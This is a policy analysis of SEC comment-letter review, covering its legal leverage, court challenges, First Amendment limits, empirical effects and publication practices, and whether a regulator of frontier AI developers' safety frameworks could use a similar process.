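In May 2026 the SEC proposed extending Item 1B to every company that files these annual reports. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) links this to the wider use of shelf registration. If more companies can sell shares quickly on the basis of their existing reports, investors should know when staff still have material questions about those reports. This reasoning is sound, although the proposal is odd in a document that mostly reduces disclosure. The wider filer-status plan has drawn many differing comments, and the SEC has not settled the final rules, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* (2026).

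CorpFin's staff can also refer a company to the SEC's Division of Enforcement, which can investigate and bring cases. Staff don't need to mention this in a comment letter because securities lawyers already know it. Most comments concern ordinary matters that wouldn't justify an investigation, so the possibility of referral mainly pushes companies to answer the serious ones.

A company can decline to explain itself, or explain very little, but it risks prosecution if it knowingly gives a materially false answer. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes such a statement to a federal agency a crime, even when the agency has no power to demand it.

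A comment can also hurt a company in a later lawsuit. Suppose staff ask a manufacturer whether it depends too heavily on one customer, and the company replies that the customer is unimportant. Six months later the customer leaves and the share price halves. Investors who sue for fraud generally have to show that the company made misleading statements knowingly or recklessly. The comment letter makes it hard for managers to argue that they had never considered the problem.

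The risk comes from ignoring a specific warning that turns out to be right. A comment letter by itself proves very little, because staff ask many questions that turn out to have good answers. With a registration statement, investors can also sue the banks managing the sale over false statements in the document. The banks' main defense is that they investigated it reasonably. A bank would struggle to argue that about a problem the SEC had pointed out, so its lawyers will probably insist on an answer.

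Finally, the company can expect the staff to review it again within three years, often through the same industry office. It may also want to sell more shares before then, using a registration statement that relies on the disputed annual report. Staff who still have concerns about that report have little reason to accelerate the sale. The company therefore has good reason to spend a few thousand dollars on a lawyer's letter now, because a minor argument about a 10-K can become expensive later.

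### Which levers would work on an AI developer?

An AI regulator modelled on CorpFin would inherit some of this leverage automatically, but lawmakers would have to create the rest.

| Lever | Why it works at the SEC | Would it exist for a safety framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Companies usually need acceleration before they can sell shares | Only if a law made a framework or model wait before taking effect or going on sale |
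| Disclosure of open comments | Item 1B requires it | A short rule could create it |
| Referral | The SEC has an enforcement division and detailed rules | Only if a law punished missing or false statements in frameworks |
| Criminal liability for false replies | The SEC is a federal agency | Yes, for a federal regulator; a state would need its own law |
| Notice in later lawsuits | Investors can sue over misleading statements | Partly, and the outcome would be much less certain |
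| Repeated dealings | Staff review companies regularly and see them when they sell shares | Yes, if the regulator kept reviewing the same developers |

The largest gap is that AI developers face no similar delay and can publish a framework or release a model without waiting for a regulator. A law could copy section 8(a) by making each new framework wait twenty days before taking effect, but if the new version were stricter than the old one, the wait would only postpone the improvement. Delaying the model's release instead would give the regulator leverage, because the developer would lose money and perhaps its lead with every week of delay. But it would also give the regulator something close to the power to approve releases.

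The pressure that lawsuits put on companies would be harder to copy for AI. An investor who loses money after a misleading statement has a well-established type of claim. Someone injured in a cyberattack that used an AI model would have to show that the developer owed them a duty and that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. A published letter from officials identifying the exact weakness could help prove that the developer knew about it, but no court has settled how much. After a large catastrophe, victims might also find nobody to sue who could pay.

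Repeated dealings should work better with AI developers than with most public companies. There are only a few frontier developers, and they revise their frameworks often, so the same officials would soon be writing to the same people again. But familiarity can also weaken a regulator, because officials who depend on developers for technical explanations may avoid questions that would spoil the relationship.

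So a new AI regulator would start with much less leverage than CorpFin. It could reasonably expect truthful answers, and publishing them would add some pressure, but it could not count on full answers.

### Is informal pressure a way around the law?

Lars Noah, a law professor, gave the best-known critique of this kind of leverage in a 1997 article on "administrative arm-twisting". He used the term for an agency that threatens to penalize a company, or to withhold something it needs, to get "voluntary" agreement to a demand the agency could not impose directly. The company gives in because fighting would hurt it more than complying. A court then has no formal order to review, and the public has no chance to object, as it would if the agency had proposed a rule.

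The SEC's power over acceleration can lead companies to make changes that no rule requires. In 2012 the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, planned to go public with a clause requiring investors to take disputes to arbitration instead of suing. No SEC rule banned the clause, and Carlyle had disclosed it. But SEC staff told the firm that they did not expect to accelerate its registration statement while the clause remained, and Carlyle dropped it.

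Staff had used a power over timing to change the terms of the deal, and no court ever decided whether that was lawful. Many people would still call the result good, since the clause would have made it harder for investors to sue. In September 2025 the SEC announced that such clauses would no longer affect its decisions on acceleration. The statute had not changed, so what a company could include in its documents depended on who was running the agency.

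Tim Wu, another law professor, defended informal pressure in a 2011 article, *Agency Threats*. When a technology or business model is new, an agency that writes a binding rule may get the facts wrong, and the mistake is then hard to undo. If the agency says nothing, harmful practices may become normal. A warning lets it state its concern and easily revise its position as it learns more. Wu thought informal methods were much harder to justify in mature industries, where officials know enough to write binding rules.

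By that test, informal regulation suits frontier AI better than it suits share offerings. A rule written two years ago about how to test a model for cyberattack skills would probably be out of date, but a regulator can comment on a model released last month.

But Noah's objection is also strongest when the facts are uncertain, because officials are then more likely to be wrong. Suppose an official mistakenly believes that one kind of test is unreliable and asks every developer to stop using it. If they all comply to avoid trouble, the mistake may go unnoticed for years. A proposed rule would at least have given outside researchers a chance to object.

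Noah's critique applies much less to a regulator that can't delay anything and publishes its letters, because developers can refuse its requests and outsiders can see what it asked for. His description fits the Trump administration's informal limits on new model releases in June 2026 far better, since developers gave up something valuable though no law required them to.

Anyone designing a comment process faces a trade-off, because whatever makes developers more likely to answer also makes their answers less voluntary. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by stating in the statute which subjects officials may ask about and what happens if a developer refuses to answer, so that officials have less need to hint.

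### When can a company go to court?

A company that dislikes a comment usually can't sue over it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, generally lets courts review only "final agency action". The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final only if it marks the end of the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. A staff comment normally meets neither condition, because staff can change their minds and the company has no duty to do what they ask.

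Courts have treated other informal letters the same way. In *Holistic Candlers v. FDA* (2012), companies that sold ear candles challenged warning letters in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told them they were breaking the law and might face enforcement. The appeals court for the District of Columbia found no final action, because the letters themselves imposed no obligation. The companies had to wait for the FDA to take a further step before a court would hear their challenge.

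The result was different in *Sackett v. EPA*, also decided in 2012. The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to restore land that it considered a protected wetland. They faced additional fines for each day they failed to comply. The Supreme Court let them sue without waiting for the agency to take them to court.

If developers were free to ignore an AI regulator's letters, they probably couldn't challenge them in court, as with the ear-candle letters. A fine for failing to change a framework would make the letters more like the order in *Sackett*, which could be challenged. It is less clear whether a fine only for failing to reply would have the same effect, though a court could well treat a formal demand backed by a penalty as final. That might be a good thing, because developers could have a judge decide whether a question was proper, and the regulator would get answers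 to the proper questions.

### When does persuasion become coercion?

The First Amendment sets another limit. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a claim by the NRA, a gun-rights group, that Maria Vullo, while running New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group because she disliked its views. According to the complaint, she told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's cut its ties to gun groups.

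The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticize an opinion and urge people to reject it, but they may not threaten government punishment to suppress it. The Court considered what the official said, what power she had over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. A lower court later held that Vullo was immune from the suit, but that did not change the Supreme Court's rule.

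An official who asks Anthropic what "significantly help" means in its weapons threshold is not punishing it for an opinion, so the situation is very different from *Vullo*. The danger would be an official who misused the process, for example by hinting that a developer's next review would go more smoothly if its chatbot were more favorable to the president. Such a hint is less threatening from an official with fewer powers, which is one advantage of a regulator without a veto.

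### Can the government make a developer explain itself?

Requiring companies to speak raises a different First Amendment problem. Under a test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts usually accept rules that make a business give customers purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. They are much more skeptical of laws that make a company express an opinion or take a position on a disputed subject.

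Even the SEC has lost a case like this. The agency required companies to report whether their products contained minerals whose sale had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies had to describe their products as not "found to be" free of such minerals. The D.C. appeals court struck down this requirement in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* in 2014 and again in 2015, because it thought the label forced companies to confess to moral responsibility for a war.

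*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI. California had required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general how, if at all, they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they handled such posts. X, formerly Twitter, sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

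A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had considered a California law to protect children online that made businesses write reports on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, and plan how to reduce it. The court found that this requirement, too, was probably unconstitutional. This decision may be the more worrying one for AI, because a report that identifies risks and describes precautions sounds a lot like a safety framework.

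There are good arguments for treating frameworks differently from the online-safety reports, which asked companies to judge whether other people's speech was harmful. A framework mostly concerns the developer's own product, such as whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent and who can access the model. In March 2026 a federal judge rejected xAI's request to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. The judge distinguished asking xAI for information about datasets from asking for its opinions on them. But that was an early ruling about data by one trial judge, and higher courts could see a compulsory framework differently.

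The legal risk also depends on what the regulator asks. It might ask for facts, such as which baseline a developer used or whether it ran a test before release, or for an opinion, such as why the developer thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. AI researchers often disagree about acceptable risk, and a law that punished a developer for refusing to give its opinion would be easier to challenge on constitutional grounds. Comments about clarity and adherence are therefore the safest to back with a penalty, while officials asking about adequacy may have to rely on voluntary answers.

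## Do comment letters change what companies disclose and do?

Companies usually disclose more about a subject after SEC staff ask about it. It is much less clear that they behave better, and one study suggests that some find another way to make their results look better than they are.

Most of this evidence comes from accounting researchers who have studied the thousands of letters the SEC has published. Cunningham and Leidner surveyed the research in 2022 and found "a variety of signals of effectiveness". But they also warned that "little is known" about whether the SEC uses its resources efficiently, as quoted in *You Are Being Targeted* (Campbell, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

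One obvious test is how many errors SEC staff catch. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Effective Is the SEC in Identifying Financial Reporting Errors?* notes that the SEC's annual performance report covers workloads and response times instead, and proposes a detection rate based on 17,624 letters from 2005 to 2014. Any such rate probably overstates the SEC's effectiveness, because it leaves out errors that nobody found.

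### Who gets a letter?

The SEC says its staff comment where they believe a company can "significantly enhance" its compliance, so the companies that get letters tend to have more room for improvement. This makes the effect of the comments harder to isolate than if staff sent them to companies at random.

Cassell, Dreher and Myers (2013) found that companies were also more likely to get a letter if they had low profits, complicated businesses, weak governance or a small audit firm, even after allowing for the factors in section 408. A struggling company with weak governance may well replace its finance chief the following year. If its next annual report is clearer, the reason might be the new finance chief rather than the letter.

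Researchers usually compare companies that got a letter with similar companies that didn't. Suppose companies that got a letter about revenue expand their discussion of it from 400 words to 700, while the comparison group goes from 400 to 550. The estimated effect of the letters is the difference between the two increases, or 150 words. The estimate is right only if both groups would have added the same amount without the letters, which is hard to check.

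It is also hard to know which companies in the comparison group were reviewed. Cunningham notes in CFA Institute's *SEC Scrutiny of ESG-Related Disclosures* (2023) that the SEC publishes correspondence only from reviews that produced a comment. A company with no letter may have passed a careful review or had no review at all. If 20 percent of a group gets letters, staff might have reviewed 40 percent and commented on half of those, or reviewed 80 percent and commented on a quarter. The group's reports would be much worse in the first case, but outsiders would see the same number of letters.

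An AI regulator could easily avoid this problem by publishing a list of every framework it reviewed, including those that drew no comments.

The choice of companies to review also raises the question of regulatory capture, in which an agency starts to serve the industry it oversees. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017) tested whether politically connected companies escaped scrutiny and found that they were *more* likely to receive comment letters, which is evidence against the simplest kind of capture. But connected companies are often large and complicated, which attracts staff attention anyway. Staff can also send a company many letters about small matters while avoiding an embarrassing issue.

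Staff also seem to follow leads from one company to the next. Campbell and colleagues studied American companies from 2004 to 2020 and found that a company was more likely to get a letter if it shared a director or an auditor with a company that had already received one. The second letter often covered the same topic. Connected companies were also more likely to correct their filings later, which suggests that staff had good reason to look. Some of the pattern could arise because companies that share directors may have similar businesses. The team reweighted the comparison group to match the connected companies more closely and used a statistical model that allows for unseen reviews, but neither method is as good as random selection.

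Staff workload may offer a better natural experiment. *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) found that staff send fewer letters when they are busy. An examiner's workload has little to do with the quality of any one company's report, so comparing companies that filed in busy and quiet periods could better isolate the letter's effect.

### What happens to the text?

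Johnston and Petacchi (2017) found that just over 17 percent of the cases they studied led to an immediate amended filing, often with revised financial statements or footnotes. Staff often accept an explanation or a promise to change the next report instead, so a case without an immediate amendment was not necessarily a failure.

Dealers in a share buy it for slightly less than they sell it for, partly to protect themselves against trading with someone who knows more than they do. The two researchers also found that the part of the price gap that provides this protection shrank after the reviews ended. Share prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, which suggests that investors found the numbers more informative.

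The researchers checked whether companies had started volunteering more information of other kinds and found no evidence that they had. That rules out one alternative explanation, but a new finance chief or a better auditor could still explain the results.

Ryans (2021) later found that the gain in the credibility of earnings came mainly from letters that his measure, based on investor attention, classed as unimportant. Perhaps companies with small problems can fix them quickly, while those with serious problems take longer to win back trust. Or the companies with small problems may already have been improving.

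Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson (2017) reported that more than half of reviews produced a letter in most of the years they examined. Later researchers cite the paper as evidence that the review process made companies' written disclosures more transparent. By fiscal 2024, the share of reviews leading to letters had fallen to about a quarter, so the earlier results may not apply to today's reviews. Staff might be saving letters for worse problems, which could make the average letter more useful, or they might be missing problems.

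Studies of a single topic are easier to interpret. Bens and colleagues studied assets that have no quoted market price of their own, so companies must estimate their value. They compared companies that SEC staff had questioned about these estimates with companies that staff had not, as summarized in Audit Analytics' *Fair Value Estimates and SEC Comment Letters*. Afterwards, the questioned companies had steadier share prices and smaller gaps between the buying and selling prices of their shares. The effect was larger in 2007–2009 than in 2010–2012. The earlier period included the financial crisis, when investors badly wanted to know what such assets were worth, so extra explanation may have been unusually valuable. But companies with many hard-to-value assets also had the most to gain as markets calmed down, so the calmer markets may explain some of the improvement.

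The most persuasive evidence on text comes from companies selling shares for the first time. Lowry, Michaely and Volkova (2016), in *Information Revelation Through Regulatory Process*, found that SEC staff wrote an average of 3.8 letters per company. They analyzed the correspondence with a program that groups words into topics by how often they appear together. They also used KL-divergence to measure how much two texts differ in the proportion of words on each topic, with zero meaning the proportions are the same.

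One study of SEC comment letters found that companies added disclosure on the precise topics staff had asked about. This is some evidence that the letters caused the changes, because a company that was just polishing its prospectus would probably have changed other parts too. A company's lawyers might have spotted the same gaps as the SEC, but it is hard to believe they did so every time.

The published version, Lowry, Michaely and Volkova's *Information Revealed through the Regulatory Process*, reports that when staff were more concerned about how a company recorded revenue, the company was more likely to withdraw its offering. If it went ahead, its shares tended to do worse. This is probably because staff had noticed a real weakness, not because their comments caused these outcomes. The researchers found that investors did not discover the weakness on their own. Staff comments can therefore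 be informative even when a company's replies change nothing.

The drawback was that these companies took longer to get to market. They were also waiting for the SEC to let their sales go ahead, so an AI developer that is not waiting on a regulator might add much less to its disclosures.

### Do other companies learn from the letters?

A regulator gets more from each letter if other companies read it and fix the same problem. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) examined risk factors, the part of the annual report where a company describes what could go wrong. It found that companies that had received no letter changed this section after the SEC questioned industry leaders and other peers.

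Their methods included cosine similarity, a standard way of comparing two texts by their word counts. It multiplies each word's count in one text by its count in the other, adds up the results, and divides by the square root of each text's sum of squared counts. Suppose last year's section used "customer" three times and "supplier" four times, this year's reverses the counts, and we ignore every other word. The square root of 3² + 4² is 5 for both years, so the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. A score of 1 would mean that the words appeared in the same proportions in both years.

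The similarity score falls when a company changes its wording, whether or not the new wording is better. For example, it would have fallen when xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its safety framework.

Studying companies that got no letter avoids much of the selection problem, since staff had not singled them out. But one event can affect a whole industry. After a large cyberattack on one retailer, SEC staff might ask the biggest chain about its defenses, while every other chain would have rewritten its risk factors even without the letter. A study would have to separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the attack.

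Comments sent to one company can also affect others that share its auditor. Bills and colleagues (2025) studied comments about goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company beyond the value of its identifiable assets. Companies were more likely to write down their goodwill if their auditor had seen more goodwill comments sent to its other clients. This is a stronger result than a change of wording, because a write-down reduces reported profit. Some of the pattern could still arise because an auditor's clients were all in the same declining industries.

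This indirect effect would probably be weaker for AI safety frameworks. CorpFin oversees thousands of companies, so a letter that improves fifty other companies' reports saves it a lot of work. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so an AI regulator could write to all of them.

AI developers would also find another company's letter easier to dismiss than public companies do. Two manufacturers follow the same accounting standard, so a question about one's segment expenses clearly matters to the other. But no two safety frameworks are alike. If officials asked Anthropic what baseline it used for its weapons threshold, a developer that defined the threshold differently could say the question did not apply. *Does Financial Statement Comparability Facilitate SEC Oversight?* finds that staff oversee accounting quality more effectively when companies' statements are easier to compare.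 A common format for frameworks might therefore help officials as much as extra staff.

Developers can already read one another's frameworks but don't seem to copy the best parts. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, the median company scored far lower than it could have by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. A public letter might still work even though good examples haven't, because other developers could learn from it what officials are likely to ask next.

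We would have trouble measuring any of this with only twelve companies, because one developer rewriting its whole framework could change the average more than all the letters combined.

### Better text or better behavior?

A company can describe its practices much more clearly without changing them. Executive pay is an example. In 2006 the SEC adopted new rules for disclosing it, and after the 2007 season of shareholder meetings staff reviewed 350 companies, according to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *The SEC Releases Report On Executive Compensation Disclosure*. Critics had complained about boilerplate, such as a stated philosophy of paying whatever was "necessary to attract and retain the talented individuals" the company needed, which gave readers no way to predict what a chief executive would earn.

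SEC staff reported in *Staff Observations in the Review of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2007) that they had asked companies for more direct and specific explanations. They published the report before they knew how companies would respond.

Robinson, Xue and Yu (2011), in *Determinants of Disclosure Noncompliance and the Effect of the SEC Review*, used SEC staff's evaluations to study which companies had failed to comply and what the review changed. Disclosures improved after companies received letters. An advantage of relying on defects the staff had identified is that the researchers did not have to invent their own measure of a good disclosure. But the disclosure rules were new, and companies would probably have improved in the second year anyway, through practice and by reading other companies' disclosures.

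Shelley Parratt, a senior official in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, said in 2009 that staff wanted investors to have the information they needed and did not aim to influence how companies paid their executives. A board could explain why it paid its chief executive $20 million, satisfy the staff and pay the same amount the next year.

The evidence on tax is more encouraging. KU School of Business' *SEC comment letters improved disclosures and tax payments, study finds* (2017) describes a study by Kubick and colleagues, which found that companies paid more tax after SEC staff questioned their tax disclosures. This surprised the researchers because the SEC's job is to inform investors, while the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects taxes. Managers may have worried that the IRS would read the letters too.

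The main rival explanation is that a very low tax bill often doesn't last. Campbell and colleagues note that companies avoiding tax are more likely to get tax comments. Suppose a company normally pays 20 percent of its profit in tax but pays 12 percent in one year because of a large deduction. Staff ask about it, and the next year the company pays 20 percent again, as it would have without the letter. A fair test would compare companies that staff questioned with companies that had equally low tax bills but were not questioned, though the second group may have had better explanations for their low bills.

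Company takeovers also provide some evidence. *The Role of External Regulators in Mergers and Acquisitions* covers 2,527 deals announced between 2005 and 2017, and links SEC comments to real financial decisions, namely whether deals closed and whether the parties revised the price. But SEC staff are presumably more likely to question a badly explained deal, and such a deal may be more likely to fail whatever the SEC does.

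*The Switch Up*, by Cunningham and a different group of colleagues, gives the clearest warning about conduct. It studies how companies manage their earnings, meaning how they make reported profit look higher or smoother than it otherwise would. Companies can do this through accounting estimates. The researchers' 2016 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance gives the example of "cookie jar" reserves, where a company sets aside too much money for future losses in a good year, then takes some back to raise its profit in a bad one. Companies can also change the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering deep discounts in December to bring forward January's sales.

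After receiving a comment letter, companies managed earnings less through accounting estimates and more through real activities, such as offering year-end discounts or cutting research. An examiner who reads the accounts can question an estimate but has no rule to cite against a discount. The switch may also have left some shareholders worse off, because cutting useful research harms the business itself, while a misleading reserve misrepresents its finances.

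The pattern is some evidence that the letters had an effect. If companies had just become more honest, both kinds of manipulation should have fallen. But a company under financial pressure might run out of room to adjust its estimates and start cutting costs at about the same time, even without a letter. Researchers also have to infer manipulation from unusual numbers, and a company that cuts research may have decided that the research wasn't working.

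An AI developer could make a similar switch. If officials asked why it gives a model only one attempt at each task when testing for cyberattack skills, the developer might write ten attempts into its framework but cut the time allowed for each. The framework would look stricter, but a dangerous model could be just as likely to be judged safe.

Officials can confirm from the new framework that the developer now promises ten attempts. They would learn about the time limit only if they knew to ask, or had someone inside the company who could see how the tests were run.

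### How the SEC handled climate risk

Climate change is more like AI risk than most subjects SEC staff review, because the losses could be large and there is little agreement on how to measure them. In 2010 the SEC published guidance on how its existing disclosure rules applied to climate change. Congress later took an interest in how staff were following up. In 2017 the SEC Office of Inspector General agreed to examine the comment process in general and leave climate to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

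The GAO found in 2018 that SEC staff had rarely commented on climate disclosures. That could mean companies were disclosing what they should, or that staff couldn't tell whether they were. An examiner who reads an annual report with no mention of flooding has little way of knowing whether the company's factories are on high ground or its managers never checked the flood risk.

Staff began asking far more climate questions in 2021. They published a sample letter that September showing companies the kinds of questions to expect, and the law firm Mintz (2023) identified 448 relevant letters sent between July 2021 and March 2023. About two-thirds of the companies that got questions like those in the sample were in energy and transport or manufacturing. The agency's priorities had changed with its leaders, but no new climate disclosure rule was in force during this period, so it seems staff could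 have asked many of these questions years earlier.

Cong, Li and colleagues, in *SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures*, studied letters from 2021 and 2022 by counting two-word phrases associated with climate change. Companies that received letters wrote more about climate risk in later annual reports. The increase was larger at companies more exposed to climate change and at those whose share prices fell more when the SEC published the letters.

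The companies with the most at stake changed most, which makes sense, but they were also under the most pressure from other sources. The SEC proposed a detailed climate rule in March 2022, and large investors were asking thousands of companies for environmental data. Counting phrases also cannot distinguish a useful estimate of flood damage from a paragraph of general concern. Companies may have a reason to prefer the general paragraph, since other research has found that SEC staff are less likely to question standardized risk factors.

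Cunningham interprets the literature as showing that staff do better with bright-line rules than with disclosures that depend heavily on a company's own judgment. Where a company puts the information matters too. Many companies discuss the environment in a separate sustainability report on their website, which SEC staff may have no responsibility to review. An AI regulator could have the same problem if it reviewed only safety frameworks while developers put the important details in the reports they publish with each model.

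The climate questions did not last. Mintz found that staff appeared to have stopped asking about some of the topics after November 2022.

Something similar happened with lawsuits. Staff comments on legal risks peaked in 2010, when the body that sets American accounting standards was considering stricter disclosure rules, and fell sharply after it dropped the idea. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insights on the Incidence, Disclosure, and Risk of Corporate Litigation* (2024) looked at non-securities lawsuits that companies went on to lose. Companies disclosed 11.0 percent of them in 2010, but only 4.4 percent in 2020. The end of the accounting project could explain both declines, since companies no longer expected a tougher standard. But if the comments contributed to disclosure in 2010, their effect faded once staff asked less often, and an AI regulator would have to keep asking about a subject even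 after others had lost interest in it.

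## What does publishing the letters add?

Researchers can study comment letters in this much detail only because the SEC publishes them, which it has done routinely since 2005. Before that, anyone who wanted to read a letter had to wait until the review was over and request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people ask federal agencies for their records. WilmerHale (2004), a law firm, noted that subscription services made these requests and passed the letters on to their customers. The letters were therefore already available before 2005, but they were easier to get for people who paid.

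In June 2004 the SEC (2004) announced that it would post letters and responses on EDGAR, its free public database of company filings, starting with reviews of documents filed after August 1. It wanted them to reach more people than those who made FOIA requests. Legal and technical problems delayed the first release, Compliance Week reported, and the SEC (2005) began publishing on May 12, 2005.

### How long readers wait

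Staff originally waited at least 45 days after finishing a review before publishing the exchange. The SEC (2011) shortened the minimum wait to 20 business days, about four weeks, starting January 1, 2012. Neither announcement set a maximum.

For years staff mostly published the letters close to the minimum wait. Jenkins (2025), in *SEC Review*, cites figures from the analyst Olga Usvyatsky showing that the lag then grew from 28 days in April 2025 to 100 days in August. The government shutdown made the delays worse. The National Law Review reports that the SEC released no exchanges that October, and Usvyatsky counted only 8 completed ones in March 2026 and 6 in April. One cause, Dunshee explains, is that staff have to find and remove personal details such as bank account numbers and tax IDs, and still do it manually.

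People who buy shares in an IPO never see the letters before they buy, because staff publish them only after the sale. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) reports that Figma, a design software company, went public on July 31, 2025, but its letters did not appear until September 25. SpaceX's letters took 31 days. The comments may have improved the prospectus that the first buyers get, but those buyers can't see what worried the staff.

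The SEC's *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018) made one exception, for letters telling a company that its registration statement is so poor that staff won't review it until the company fixes it. Staff now publish these letters within ten calendar days of sending them, while investors can still use the warning.

An AI regulator would need to work at about that speed. If its backlog were as long as CorpFin's this spring, a letter about Anthropic's February 2026 policy would have come out after the company had replaced that policy four times.

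### How companies protect their secrets

A company can ask the SEC to keep part of its response confidential under Rule 83. It submits a complete version, which staff read, and a redacted version, which the SEC publishes. Staff challenge confidentiality requests that are obviously too broad. Anyone can also file a FOIA request for the missing passages, and the SEC must then decide whether the company's claim is valid.

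Companies can also lend staff supporting documents. Suppose staff ask a manufacturer why it hasn't disclosed a dispute with a supplier, and the manufacturer sends the contract to show that little money is at stake. Rule 418(b), for registration statements, and Rule 12b-4, for periodic reports, require staff to return such material if the company requested its return when supplying it and meets certain other conditions. The public would then see the question and a short reply, but not the contract that resolved the question.

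In September 2004 a committee of American Bar Association lawyers told the SEC that supplementary material often convinces staff that no change is necessary. The committee warned that if the SEC routinely posted such material, companies would ask to discuss problems by phone instead. The lawyers had clients to protect, but they were probably right that people put less in writing when they expect strangers to read it. But if the SEC allows the material to be returned to companies, the public record can be least complete in the cases where the company persuaded the staff.

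### Did the letters work better once they were public?

Publishing the letters lets investors put pressure on a company, but it also lets other companies see what SEC staff are looking for, and therefore what they are not looking for. IESE Business School compares the regulators' choice to the one police faced after the Boston Marathon bombing, when releasing photos of the suspects could bring help from the public but could also tip the suspects off.

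Duro, Heese and Ormazabal (2019) tested which effect was stronger. They used FOIA requests to find out which companies had received letters before the policy changed, then compared those private reviews with later public ones. The reviews covered annual reports from 1998 to 2013. They measured how strongly each company's share price reacted to earnings announcements in the 360 days before a review started and the 360 days after. A stronger reaction suggests that investors find the announcements more informative.

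The reaction was about 10 percent stronger after public reviews, but the researchers found no substantial change after private ones. After public reviews, companies also relied less on discretionary accounting estimates, had to correct their accounts less often and wrote longer explanations. The effect was larger at companies with more big, long-term institutional shareholders, the investors most likely to read the letters and complain.

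This is the best evidence that publication matters, and it suggests that private letters are rather weak. But all the private reviews took place before the public ones, and staff had been reviewing many more companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Comparing each company with its own recent past reduces this problem, but it can't rule out that reviews simply got better in the mid-2000s.

Publication might also make the staff work harder, since outsiders can judge the staff's letters as well as the companies' answers. Guo and Tian (2024), in *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort*, used records of which EDGAR documents SEC employees had opened. After letters became public, staff opened more filings and more documents within each filing, and they finished reviews sooner. The increase was larger for companies whose letters were likely to attract more attention.

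People who open the letters may not read them carefully, though. Duro and his colleagues found that public letters were shorter and covered fewer financial reporting topics than private ones, although more supervisors worked on them. The number of topics doesn't show whether staff dropped trivial comments, which would be an improvement, or avoided questions that could embarrass them.

Publicity may also make it harder to go easy on well-connected companies. In *Regulatory Transparency and the Alignment of Private and Public Enforcement*, Hutton, Shu and Zheng (2020) found that companies that gave more money to political campaigns were less likely to get a comment letter before the change and more likely to get one afterwards. Heese and colleagues' finding that connected companies get more letters may therefore hold only when the letters are public. For an AI regulator that deals with a dozen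 developers, several of them rich and politically active, this may be the strongest argument for publication.

### Who reads the letters?

Few people read the comment letters on the SEC's own website. In a 2014 working paper, Dechow, Lawrence and Ryans found that the average annual report got almost 30 requests on EDGAR the day after it appeared, while the comment letters about it got 0.3. Over 50 days, the letters drew 1.7 percent as many requests as the reports. These figures exclude people who read the letters through paid data services.

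The SEC made the letters hard to find. EDGAR listed them by the date they were written rather than the date they were released, so a newly released letter might appear below months of other filings on a company's page. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* told the researchers in 2013 that most of them hadn't known the letters existed. An AI regulator could avoid this with one web page that lists the most recently released letters first.

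But a few readers may be enough. Share prices fell faster after the release of letters that people downloaded more often. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they have a good reason to read letters that other investors ignore and to tell those investors about them.

A company's executives know what is in the letters before the public does, and the waiting period gives them a chance to sell first. Dechow, Lawrence and Ryans (2016), in *SEC Comment Letters and Insider Sales*, found unusually heavy selling by insiders just before the SEC released letters about how companies record revenue. In the 2014 version, they started with 6,728 exchanges about annual reports and selected the 1,299 that raised revenue questions, because investors were more likely to care about those. They then compared sales by directors and officers with sales at the same companies on random dates three to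 six months earlier or later.

In the five days before release, insiders sold about 70 percent more than usual, and about three times the usual amount at companies with the most short selling. Insider sales did not increase significantly before the release of other letters. Over the 50 days after release, share prices drifted down by 1 to 5 percent at companies where insiders had sold.

The evidence doesn't perfectly fit the obvious explanation that executives sold to avoid losses. Prices barely moved at first, so insiders at the heavily shorted companies saved only about $6,200 per company by selling before release instead of the day after. Insider sales were also unusually high in the ten days after release, when selling is much easier to defend. Some executives may have sold because they were worried about their company in general.

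Jenkins (2026), in *Do Delayed Staff Comment Letter Releases Enhance Insider Trading Risks?*, suggests that companies watch their insiders' trades more closely now that the SEC takes longer to release comment letters. Nobody has yet tested whether longer delays lead to more insider selling before the letters are released. An AI developer with publicly traded shares, such as Google or Meta, would face the same risk if officials had privately questioned the security of its best model.

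### Do published letters lead to lawsuits?

In May 2014, SEC staff asked the 3D printer maker 3D Systems how it calculated its organic growth, meaning growth that doesn't come from buying other companies. Shareholders sued in June 2015, partly over the company's organic growth rates. Their lawyers might have found the problem without the SEC's question.

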